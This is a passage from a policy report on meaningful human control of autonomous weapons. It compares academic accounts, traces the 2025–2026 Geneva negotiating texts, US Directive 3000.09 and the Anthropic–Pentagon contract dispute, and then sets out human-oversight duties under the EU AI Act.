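- The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. If the driver believes that the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is steering.
- The people responsible have the ability and the authority to control the system.
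- Explicit links connect human decisions with the system's actions. People know when they decide something that they will be responsible for its effects, and investigators can readily identify the decisions behind any outcome.

The property concerning ability and authority can be written as ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility. Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for something over which they have no authority. A driver whose car sounds the alarm at the last second still has full authority over the steering wheel but hardly any ability to avoid the crash. A manager who has the final say on hiring but signs off the software's recommendations without assessing the candidates has a similar problem. In both cases, the formal power to decide hides a lack of control, which none of the earlier lists made as clear.

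Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require organisations to log all relevant human decisions, which they acknowledge may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. They also concede that the moral limits on a system's use will remain imprecise, and that a system's compliance with them cannot be judged with a yes or no. The properties they propose are therefore more useful for designing systems than for ruling on them in court.

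### Control spread over many people

A fairly ordinary air strike poses a problem for all these accounts. Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, described one in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. An F-16 is to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommendation of which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis, and in this weather will probably never see the compound.

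The F-16 pilot's part in this mission resembles that of the person with the light bulb, even though an F-16 is not an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof concludes that analysis should focus on whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, rather than on the operator, because many people exercise control at different stages of the targeting process. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the journal version, argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

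This is a good objection to any test that examines only the operator, but a weaker defense of autonomous weapons. In the F-16 case, identifiable people chose the compound, even if the pilot was not one of them. When a swarm searches for vehicles that match a profile, nobody at any stage has chosen the particular vehicle it hits. Umbrello (2021) concluded that "full" autonomy is unproblematic when military planning is combined with design for tracking and tracing. That conclusion seems premature, because there would still be nobody who chose the particular target.

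*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, accepts that many people share control. But it argues that decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where somebody has to judge the specific attack. In the report's view, the core problem is that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The report requires the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it is used, and effective influence over how it functions in that attack.

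The user can reach this certainty by combining limits on the weapon, controls on its environment and human supervision. The limits cover the weapon's targets, area, operating time and explosive effect. The environmental controls include exclusion zones at sea, and fences and warning signs on land. The ICRC proposed much the same measures to governments a year later. The right combination depends on the situation, and some measures can partly make up for the absence of others. But people still have a duty to judge distinction and proportionality, even when the zone is empty or the target profile is narrow.

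Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four ways a person can help choose a target. The person may deliberate about each target before any use of force, choose from a list the machine provides, approve a target the machine has selected, or only be able to veto an attack the machine is carrying out. Boulanin and colleagues regard a weapon as an autonomous one "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one if people choose from the list or give approval without really examining the target.

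They built this classification on earlier work by Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and colleagues. In their 2021 article, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. They derive three human roles from the main objections to autonomous weapons. People must act as a fail-safe when a weapon is about to cause unlawful harm, bear responsibility, and, as moral agents, make the decisions that affect human life and dignity. The level of control can vary as long as people keep all three roles.

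Amoroso and Tamburrini then add a rule for cases of doubt. Humans must have a high level of control over selecting and attacking targets by default, and a weapon may operate with less only if states have agreed internationally on an exception for that weapon and that use. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, would be a plausible candidate for an exception, but the Harpy NG would not, because it searches for a long time and has little ability to distinguish between objects. No other account is as clear about who bears the burden of proof. However, the large military powers seem unlikely to accept the rule, because any government whose agreement was necessary could hold up an exception for another country's air defences.

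### Five weapons, four tests

These authors discuss only some of the five weapons described at the start, so most of the verdicts below on whether a person has meaningful control are inferences from the conditions they set.

| Weapon | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Tracking and tracing | Boulanin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | Yes, for short periods of defensive fire | Yes | Yes, if it would spare an airliner and an officer understands its limits | Yes, with a clear zone and a crew able to switch it off |
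| Anti-personnel landmine | No | Perhaps on the day a soldier lays it, not years later | Usually not | No |
| Radar-hunting munition | Only for a short search of a small area | Yes, with good intelligence about the radars there | Only where every radar is one the commander has good reason to destroy | Only with tight limits on time and area, and no civilians nearby |
| Drone that steers itself in its last seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it would not switch to another vehicle | Yes |
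| Swarm attacking whatever fits a profile | No, if one decision covers several attacks | Possibly | Not in a town, possibly in empty desert | Not in a town, possibly elsewhere with supervision |

The gun and the self-steering drone meet every account's conditions, at least in good circumstances. The accounts give different results for the landmine because they cover different moments of its use. A soldier who lays a mine consciously decides to use a very simple device. If the front runs through the field that day, the soldier may also know enough to judge the act lawful, which is roughly what Horowitz and Scharre require. Their conditions do not specify how long that knowledge has to remain accurate. Article 36's conditions do address time, and the mine fails them because information about the surroundings goes out of date and nobody can stop a mine once it is in the ground.

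Under tracking and tracing, the landmine has the opposite problem to an AI weapon. It easily satisfies tracing, because anyone can understand what a mine does, but it fails tracking, because it responds to pressure and would explode in the same way under a child. The exception is when a commander wants nobody at all to cross the field, since the mine then does exactly what the commander intends. By the same reasoning as in the case of the unlawful attack, the mine is then under meaningful human control, but the 1997 treaty still bans it.

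In the swarm case, the proposals differ on what the commander must have decided. Suppose the drones destroy a group of tanks and, two hours later, find another group parked beside a market. For Horowitz and Scharre, one well-informed decision at launch might cover both attacks, if the commander had good reason to expect only lawful targets in the zone. For Article 36, the second group is a new attack and needs a new human judgement. The tracking condition depends on whether the drones would hold back because of the market. Drones that were better at recognising markets might meet this condition, but Article 36 would still require a new judgement. Boulanin and colleagues would probably shorten the time limit and shrink the zone until the commander could be reasonably certain that it contained no such market. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule, the commander could not launch the swarm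 until states had agreed on an exception.

### Is the term too vague to be law?

Such different verdicts raise the question of whether "meaningful human control" could work as a legal rule. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become an "empty platitude", and the abstract of *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* states that nobody knows what it means in practice. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues, by contrast, that one common element, requiring commanders to gather information about an attack, adds nothing because the law of war already obliges them to do so.

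Article 36 has an answer to both complaints. It chose "meaningful" to mark a threshold that states would then have to define, and they would have had to define "appropriate" or "sufficient" too. It agrees that existing law implies human judgement over attacks, but wants states to say so explicitly because they could otherwise interpret "attack" so broadly that the law would require very little human judgement.

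Defenders of the term "meaningful human control" can also point to proportionality, which is vague too. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive" in relation to the destruction of a bridge, yet states have accepted the rule as binding, so vagueness alone does not disqualify a legal standard. But a commander applying proportionality at least knows what to weigh against what. "Meaningful human control" does not specify whether to examine the operator, the commander or the whole organisation, or whether to assess control at launch or at impact. Lawyers argue about proportionality mostly in hard cases, while the accounts of control lead to different conclusions about the Harpy, which has existed for decades. The comparison would be more persuasive if states first adopted a list of elements such as Article 36's.

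Even people who worked on the idea early disagree about its scope. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* insists on control over attacks at the most basic tactical level. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by a writer who briefed CCW delegates on the subject in 2016, denies that the earliest version of the idea required physical control of the weapon. It describes human control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. An army could satisfy that description with good doctrine and procedures, which is close to what Roorda proposed.

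Recent writers have extended the term further. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful human control of AI by the US Department of Defense, and places it in a long history of machines gradually taking over human functions. If the transfer is gradual, asking whether a person is in or out of the loop may be of little use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), an overview of control over AI in general, requires people to understand how a system makes decisions. It adds that people who can prove they met reasonable control obligations at the critical stage have a clearer position when something goes wrong. But it also claims that control ensures the system's alignment with human values and social norms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had deliberately kept control and alignment separate, and a term that covers both will be even harder to apply as law.

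To make the term narrower, Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging each weapon by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are measurable, so states could set numerical limits on them for particular classes of weapon. Article 36 and the SIPRI and ICRC report both favour such limits on duration and area. For example, a rule might allow a munition to search for armoured vehicles for no more than thirty minutes, within a zone that civilians have left. Governments would argue about the thirty minutes, but officers would know how to follow the rule. Discernment, the ability to tell one target from another, is much harder to express as a number.

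## The wording that governments have accepted

At the start of 2026, governments negotiating in Geneva were working from a draft that listed limits on how long a weapon may search, and over how wide an area, among other measures for keeping people in control. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report on 4 September without several of those measures. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists intermediate versions dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September. These versions and the recorded debates show roughly when many of the clauses were dropped and who objected to them.

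### The draft of December 2025

The sentence on control in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems), began: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". The purpose was to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons complied with international law, in particular IHL. "Context-appropriate" allowed the amount of control to vary, so that a ship's gun at sea might need less of it than a drone over a town. A second paragraph set out five measures that states "should" take:

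- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. One way to do this is to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may carry out by itself.
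- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning as it goes.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter, and its users direct it only against military objects.

These measures would have given a commander releasing a swarm reason to cap the number of vehicles the drones could hit, the zone and the hours, though none of the five set a numerical limit. They would also have ruled out drones that could start treating lorries as armoured vehicles halfway through the mission. But because the fourth measure said "and/or", a self-destruct timer would have satisfied it even if nobody could call the drones back. The first measure did not specify whether a human had to make the legal assessment for each attack or could make it once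 for the whole mission, a question on which Article 36 disagreed with Horowitz and Scharre.

The draft also had firmer clauses, including one that prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects in attack as IHL requires. Under another, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from small quantities for training and countermeasures.

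In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), delivered in January, Human Rights Watch complained that the chair had deleted a requirement found in an earlier version of the draft, that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. A clause with the same four terms was back in the draft by June, but the experts removed it again in September.

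### What the experts adopted

The South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 compared the June draft with the final report in detail in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Human Rights Watch listed further changes, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarised a Washington Post investigation of 26 September. The table combines these accounts with the chair's description of the report.

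| December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Human judgement and control" is needed | "Control and human judgement" is needed |
| The standard is international law, in particular IHL | The standard is narrower |
| A human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | No mention of ethics, and no human review of targets that AI has identified |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | No limit on the number of attacks |
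| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Deleted |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Not among the reported deletions |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | Restriction to military objects gone by July |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Deleted |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Deleted |

Delegates argued until the end over the word order in the first row. In September 2025, Pakistan had explained that judgement means answering legal questions: whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken every feasible step to reduce it. Control, in its account, is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. When "human" comes first, it plausibly applies to both terms, whereas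 "control and human judgement" requires only the judgement to be human. According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan opposed the new order because it left room for control without human involvement. The magazine attributes the change to the United States and others.

Three days before the adoption, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to link the word "human" to both nouns, but they did not. Human Rights Watch and IANS still summarised the report as requiring human control and judgement. That is a natural summary for a news item, but the new wording leaves this reading open to dispute. A machine that regulates another machine is exercising control in an engineer's sense. A government that wanted to defend a fully automated safety check could try to rely on that sense, though it would be a strained reading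 of a text about the role of people.

The second row matters for policing. In December the standard was international law, "in particular" IHL, and Human Rights Watch valued that phrase because it also covered human rights law. The organisation now reports that only IHL remains. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the standard a little more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict, in a speech recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Many lawyers hold that human rights law also applies during armed conflict, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. Neither covers a police force using an armed robot in peacetime.

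The restriction to military objects was dropped from the draft earlier and more quietly. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the last session, the ICRC asked governments to restore it in a narrower form that would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. It gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus is a lawful target while they are using it, but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. A tank does not change status in this way, so a weapon restricted to tanks depends less on up-to-date information from its users. The ICRC also repeated its call for a ban on weapons that target people, which the draft did not contain.

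A change of verb softened another requirement. In December, the text required states to ensure that people in the chain of command understood what a weapon could and could not do. On 3 September the chair explained, in a session transcribed in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would now require only that the weapon can be understood. Governments can comply with this more easily, but it helps much less in the case Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, where a commander overestimates a weapon that someone else understands well.

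### Which weapons the report covers

The report's definition determines which weapons need control. Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Before the adoption, the chair put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not taken them up.

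He also distinguished between specific targets and classes of target. A weapon apparently falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation of vehicles. It remains inside if they have given it only a class of targets and the weapon itself identifies which objects belong to that class. Under the report, the radar-hunting munition and the profile-matching swarm are therefore autonomous weapons, while the drone that steers itself onto a truck its pilot has marked is probably not.

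Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL:Talk! analysis, thinks the definition may cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier versions covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted version requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review that many states must carry out on new weapons. Still, after a decade of failing to agree on what an autonomous weapon was, governments now have a definition that none of the 128 parties blocked.

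### Who asked for the deletions

On 3 September the chair himself withdrew the clause on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but accepted it. Most speakers that day were prepared to adopt the remaining text. South Korea's delegate thought the group had reached its goal. Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said any wholesale deletion or further dilution would be "untenable", according to the United Nations transcript.

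The experts diluted it further the next day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, according to the Washington Post, as reported by IANS. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave the room. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries had. The revisions came so fast that smaller delegations struggled to keep up, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation. The Post reports that the two countries removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and the requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

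The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

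Russia, India and Israel had also raised objections earlier that week, 한겨레21 reports, saying that nobody knew what "explainable" and "traceable" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Traceability meant recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators could reconstruct them, and predictability meant being able to anticipate its behaviour reliably in foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The clause in the earlier draft had said "adequately predictable", so Pakistan seems to have had the stronger argument, but that was not enough under the consensus rule.

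States also disagreed about the clause on unforeseeable effects. Israel wanted to delete the word "anticipated" and keep only "limited". It argued that IHL requires commanders to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm with the information they have, but does not require them to foresee what the weapon itself will do for its use to be lawful. The United States objected that the clause merely duplicated another provision requiring lawful use. These objections are hard to reconcile, because a clause that only repeated existing law would not demand more than that law, as Israel complained it did. Austria saw no reason to remove the clause, because it fully reflected existing obligations, as the United States also held, and no delegation had questioned it before.

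Israel's point has some merit for ordinary weapons. A gunner who fires a shell at a bridge cannot foresee that a cyclist will ride onto it, and the law does not punish the gunner for that. But the user of an autonomous weapon may also not know which object it will strike. The SIPRI and ICRC study treated this as the core problem, and the deleted clause addressed it most directly.

### Turkey's reading

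Shortly before the last round of editing, Turkey asked the chair to put a statement on the record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey understood "must" in the text to restate obligations that each state already had. It pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the most detailed rules on precautions in attack. It also did not accept that the text reflected customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

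Turkey also said it understood the clause on mission parameters to still allow weapons to act autonomously within parameters that a human had authorised earlier, for example to navigate or protect themselves. The clause was evidently still in the draft when the delegate spoke, but 한겨레21 did not find it in the final report, so the experts must have deleted it during the night.

The statement seems accurate about the report's legal force. France and Portugal, which were much friendlier to the draft, had both reminded delegates that they were not writing a treaty. Whether the words would add anything to the law if a treaty later adopted them is a separate question. A cap on the number of attacks, or a ban on a weapon changing its own mission, would have gone beyond what IHL spells out. Since both are gone, the remaining sentence about control is much easier to read as Turkey does, as a reminder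 to obey existing law.

Russia took a similar position at the preparatory meeting the following week, repeating its view that each state should choose its own methods of control. Austria warned there against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which is roughly what the adopted wording permits.

### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, before negotiators in Geneva had a draft, and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that American diplomats cite in Geneva. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous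 weapons or require a person to approve each shot, though people often take it for a ban or a promise to keep a human in the loop.

The directive is more specific about testing and limits on attacks. Engineers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intent, or else stop or request further instructions. These time and area limits resemble those in the December draft, except that the commander sets them and no outside body checks them.

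An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials twice, first before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Under the 2023 version the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, along with the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

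- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects, not people, which covers the Phalanx;
- supervised systems that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

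The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The first exemption rests on almost the same distinction that the chair in Geneva drew between a group of targets that people have picked and a class of targets that the machine has to interpret. The American and international approaches are now close, at least on the definition.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive and the UN text differ surprisingly widely on safeguards. The directive ties weapons that use AI to the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include traceability and reliability. According to the Post, as summarised by 凤凰网, several of the directive's provisions resemble those that American diplomats helped to remove from the UN text. A government can, without contradiction, require something of its own forces and refuse to let other countries hold it to that requirement. But if it does, it is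 hard to argue, as some delegations did, that the terms mean nothing.

A domestic policy is also easier to change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave officials 90 days to update the directive. By late September, around the end of that period, the government had not published a new version. American diplomats were negotiating in Geneva while the directive was under revision, and other governments could not know which parts of it would remain.

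### A limit set by contract

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, tried to impose a control requirement on the Pentagon through its software terms. The company had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as had three competitors. Its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would have overridden both exclusions. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

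Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He justified the exclusion on weapons by saying that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. His objection differs from the one about dignity and is closer to the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons.

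The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude in that way, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A serious argument for this position is that voters can remove a president and Congress can pass a law on autonomous weapons, whereas nobody elected a software company's managers. The opposing argument is that Congress had not passed such a law, so in practice "any lawful use" left the decision to the department.

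On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued in March, and two courts have issued rulings, neither of them about whether a weapon needs a human in control. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later in March, finding that the government had probably been punishing the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

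The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the deadline. The terms prohibit using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The protection therefore depends on those rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of each attack, and the department can rewrite it without asking OpenAI.

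Anthropic's stricter terms excluded fully autonomous weapons, but that exclusion did not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve, however little time they have for each one. The US military used the company's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to earlier Post reporting cited by IANS.

### Nuclear launch

The United States and China have agreed on one sentence about human control. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The governments did not have to qualify "human control" with "appropriate" or "context-appropriate", and they do not seem to have argued about the order of the words.

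Both leaders could accept the sentence partly because it required them to give up nothing. Presidents and party leaders want to keep the decision to launch for themselves, whereas letting a machine pick out a tank takes a decision away from a lieutenant and may help the lieutenant's side win. Speed also matters less in a nuclear launch. An air-defence crew may have seconds to deal with dozens of incoming missiles, but a nuclear power whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait, and has good reason to if the warning might be false. A mistake by either country could also destroy the other, so each gains from its rival's restraint as well as its own.

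The Cold War suggests that self-interest does not entirely settle the matter. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that a retaliatory order would get through if an attack killed its leaders, but its designers reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

The commitment was also easier to make because it was a political statement by two leaders, which required no treaty ratification, inspections or consent from other countries. They did not have to define a nuclear weapon, or worry that the definition might cover something their navies had used since the 1980s. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the satellites, radars and software used to warn a leader of an attack. A president with ten minutes to act on a warning assembled by an AI system, and no way to check it, would still meet the statement's requirement for human control.

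## Human oversight in civilian AI law

The European Union has no binding rules on autonomous weapons, but its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed rules for civilian AI systems according to the risk they pose. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and assessing asylum claims. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. For software that ranks job applicants, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is an employer.

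One of the duties is human oversight, the civilian counterpart of human control over weapons. People must be able to understand a system, monitor it and, if necessary, overrule it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 contains the main rule. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the Act, gives the current wording. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The duty therefore starts before anyone buys the system. A hiring tool that immediately deleted rejected applications would probably break this rule, even if the recruiters using it were conscientious.

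Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in any misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph particularly emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is thus an additional safeguard, and a provider cannot excuse a badly trained model because a person checks its output.

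Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, much like the "context-appropriate" control of the Geneva draft. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that hides an applicant's score until the recruiter has read the application. The provider can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter reread one in twenty rejections. Either kind may be enough alone, so a provider can leave much of the oversight to deployers. *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, makes providers responsible for the basic tools of oversight and deployers for assigning people to use them.

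Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseers must be able to do:

- They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults. A recruiter should know, for instance, if the developers trained the tool on applications from a single industry.
- They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- They must interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well, or a better result than 70 per cent of the other applicants.
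- They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene or halt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. This is easy with a hiring tool and harder with software that runs the pumps of a waterworks.

The person with the light bulb in Horowitz and Scharre's example would fail this test. But paragraph 4 requires only that the provider enable people to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". An overseer could have all five abilities and still approve every rejection, for example by being aware of automation bias but not resisting it. Someone could then argue that the system was not "effectively overseen" as paragraph 1 requires, but the text sets no measure of effectiveness.

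Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that one of the two may be the system's operator and that it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

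Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users of the technology, need not apply the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule may therefore bind mainly private operators, such as stadium operators looking for banned fans, in countries that allow such use.

### Whom the deployer must appoint

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This would rule out a trainee who lacks the authority to reopen a rejected application without a manager's consent, or a manager who is not competent to oversee the tool because they never learned how it works. The Delft group's formula for ability, authority and responsibility would rule out the same appointments.

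Neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee or sets how long each should take. A recruiter could be well trained and have full authority but still have to check 400 rejections in a morning. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but only if a regulator or court interpreted it that way, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The disarmament group Article 36 had explicitly asked for timely judgement in the case of weapons.

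Deployers have several other duties that make oversight easier for outsiders to check. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A log showing that somebody confirmed 300 rejections in ten minutes would be fairly good evidence of rubber-stamping. If deployers have reason to think that normal use of the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before introducing a high-risk system, and deployers must tell most people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

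The EU has weakened a related duty. The 2024 Act required companies to make their best efforts to ensure that staff working with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, companies have only had to support the development of that literacy, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level. The amended Act keeps the specific requirement for trained overseers, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces unchanged.

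### The dates and the missing standards

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published a regulation postponing them, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The Act should now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

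| Type of high-risk system | When the duties begin |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market when their category's date arrives | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
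| Parts of the EU's large migration, border and police databases that were in place before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Under the rule on older systems, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same model to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. Software companies update their products often, so the exemption may not last long. Still, it gives them a reason to launch early and keep later changes small.

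The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up the responsible national authorities. The Commission had first proposed that the countdown to the rules applying should start only after it confirmed that standards were ready. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A further delay would therefore require a new law.

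Companies care about the standards because a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. A European standard becomes harmonised when the EU publishes its reference in the Official Journal. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced such a reference for EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard concerns how a provider runs its organisation. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate one on logging, transparency and human oversight.

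If that standard specifies how a stop function should work or what information an overseer's screen must show, most providers will probably build exactly that. Technical committees rather than legislators would then decide much of what "effectively overseen" means in practice. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

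### Practices that oversight cannot make lawful

Like the ICRC's proposal for weapons, the AI Act has two tiers. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet the requirements, while Article 5 prohibits some practices outright. The original list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, had eight:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty, with similar results;
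- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of the score;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other things;
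- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions.

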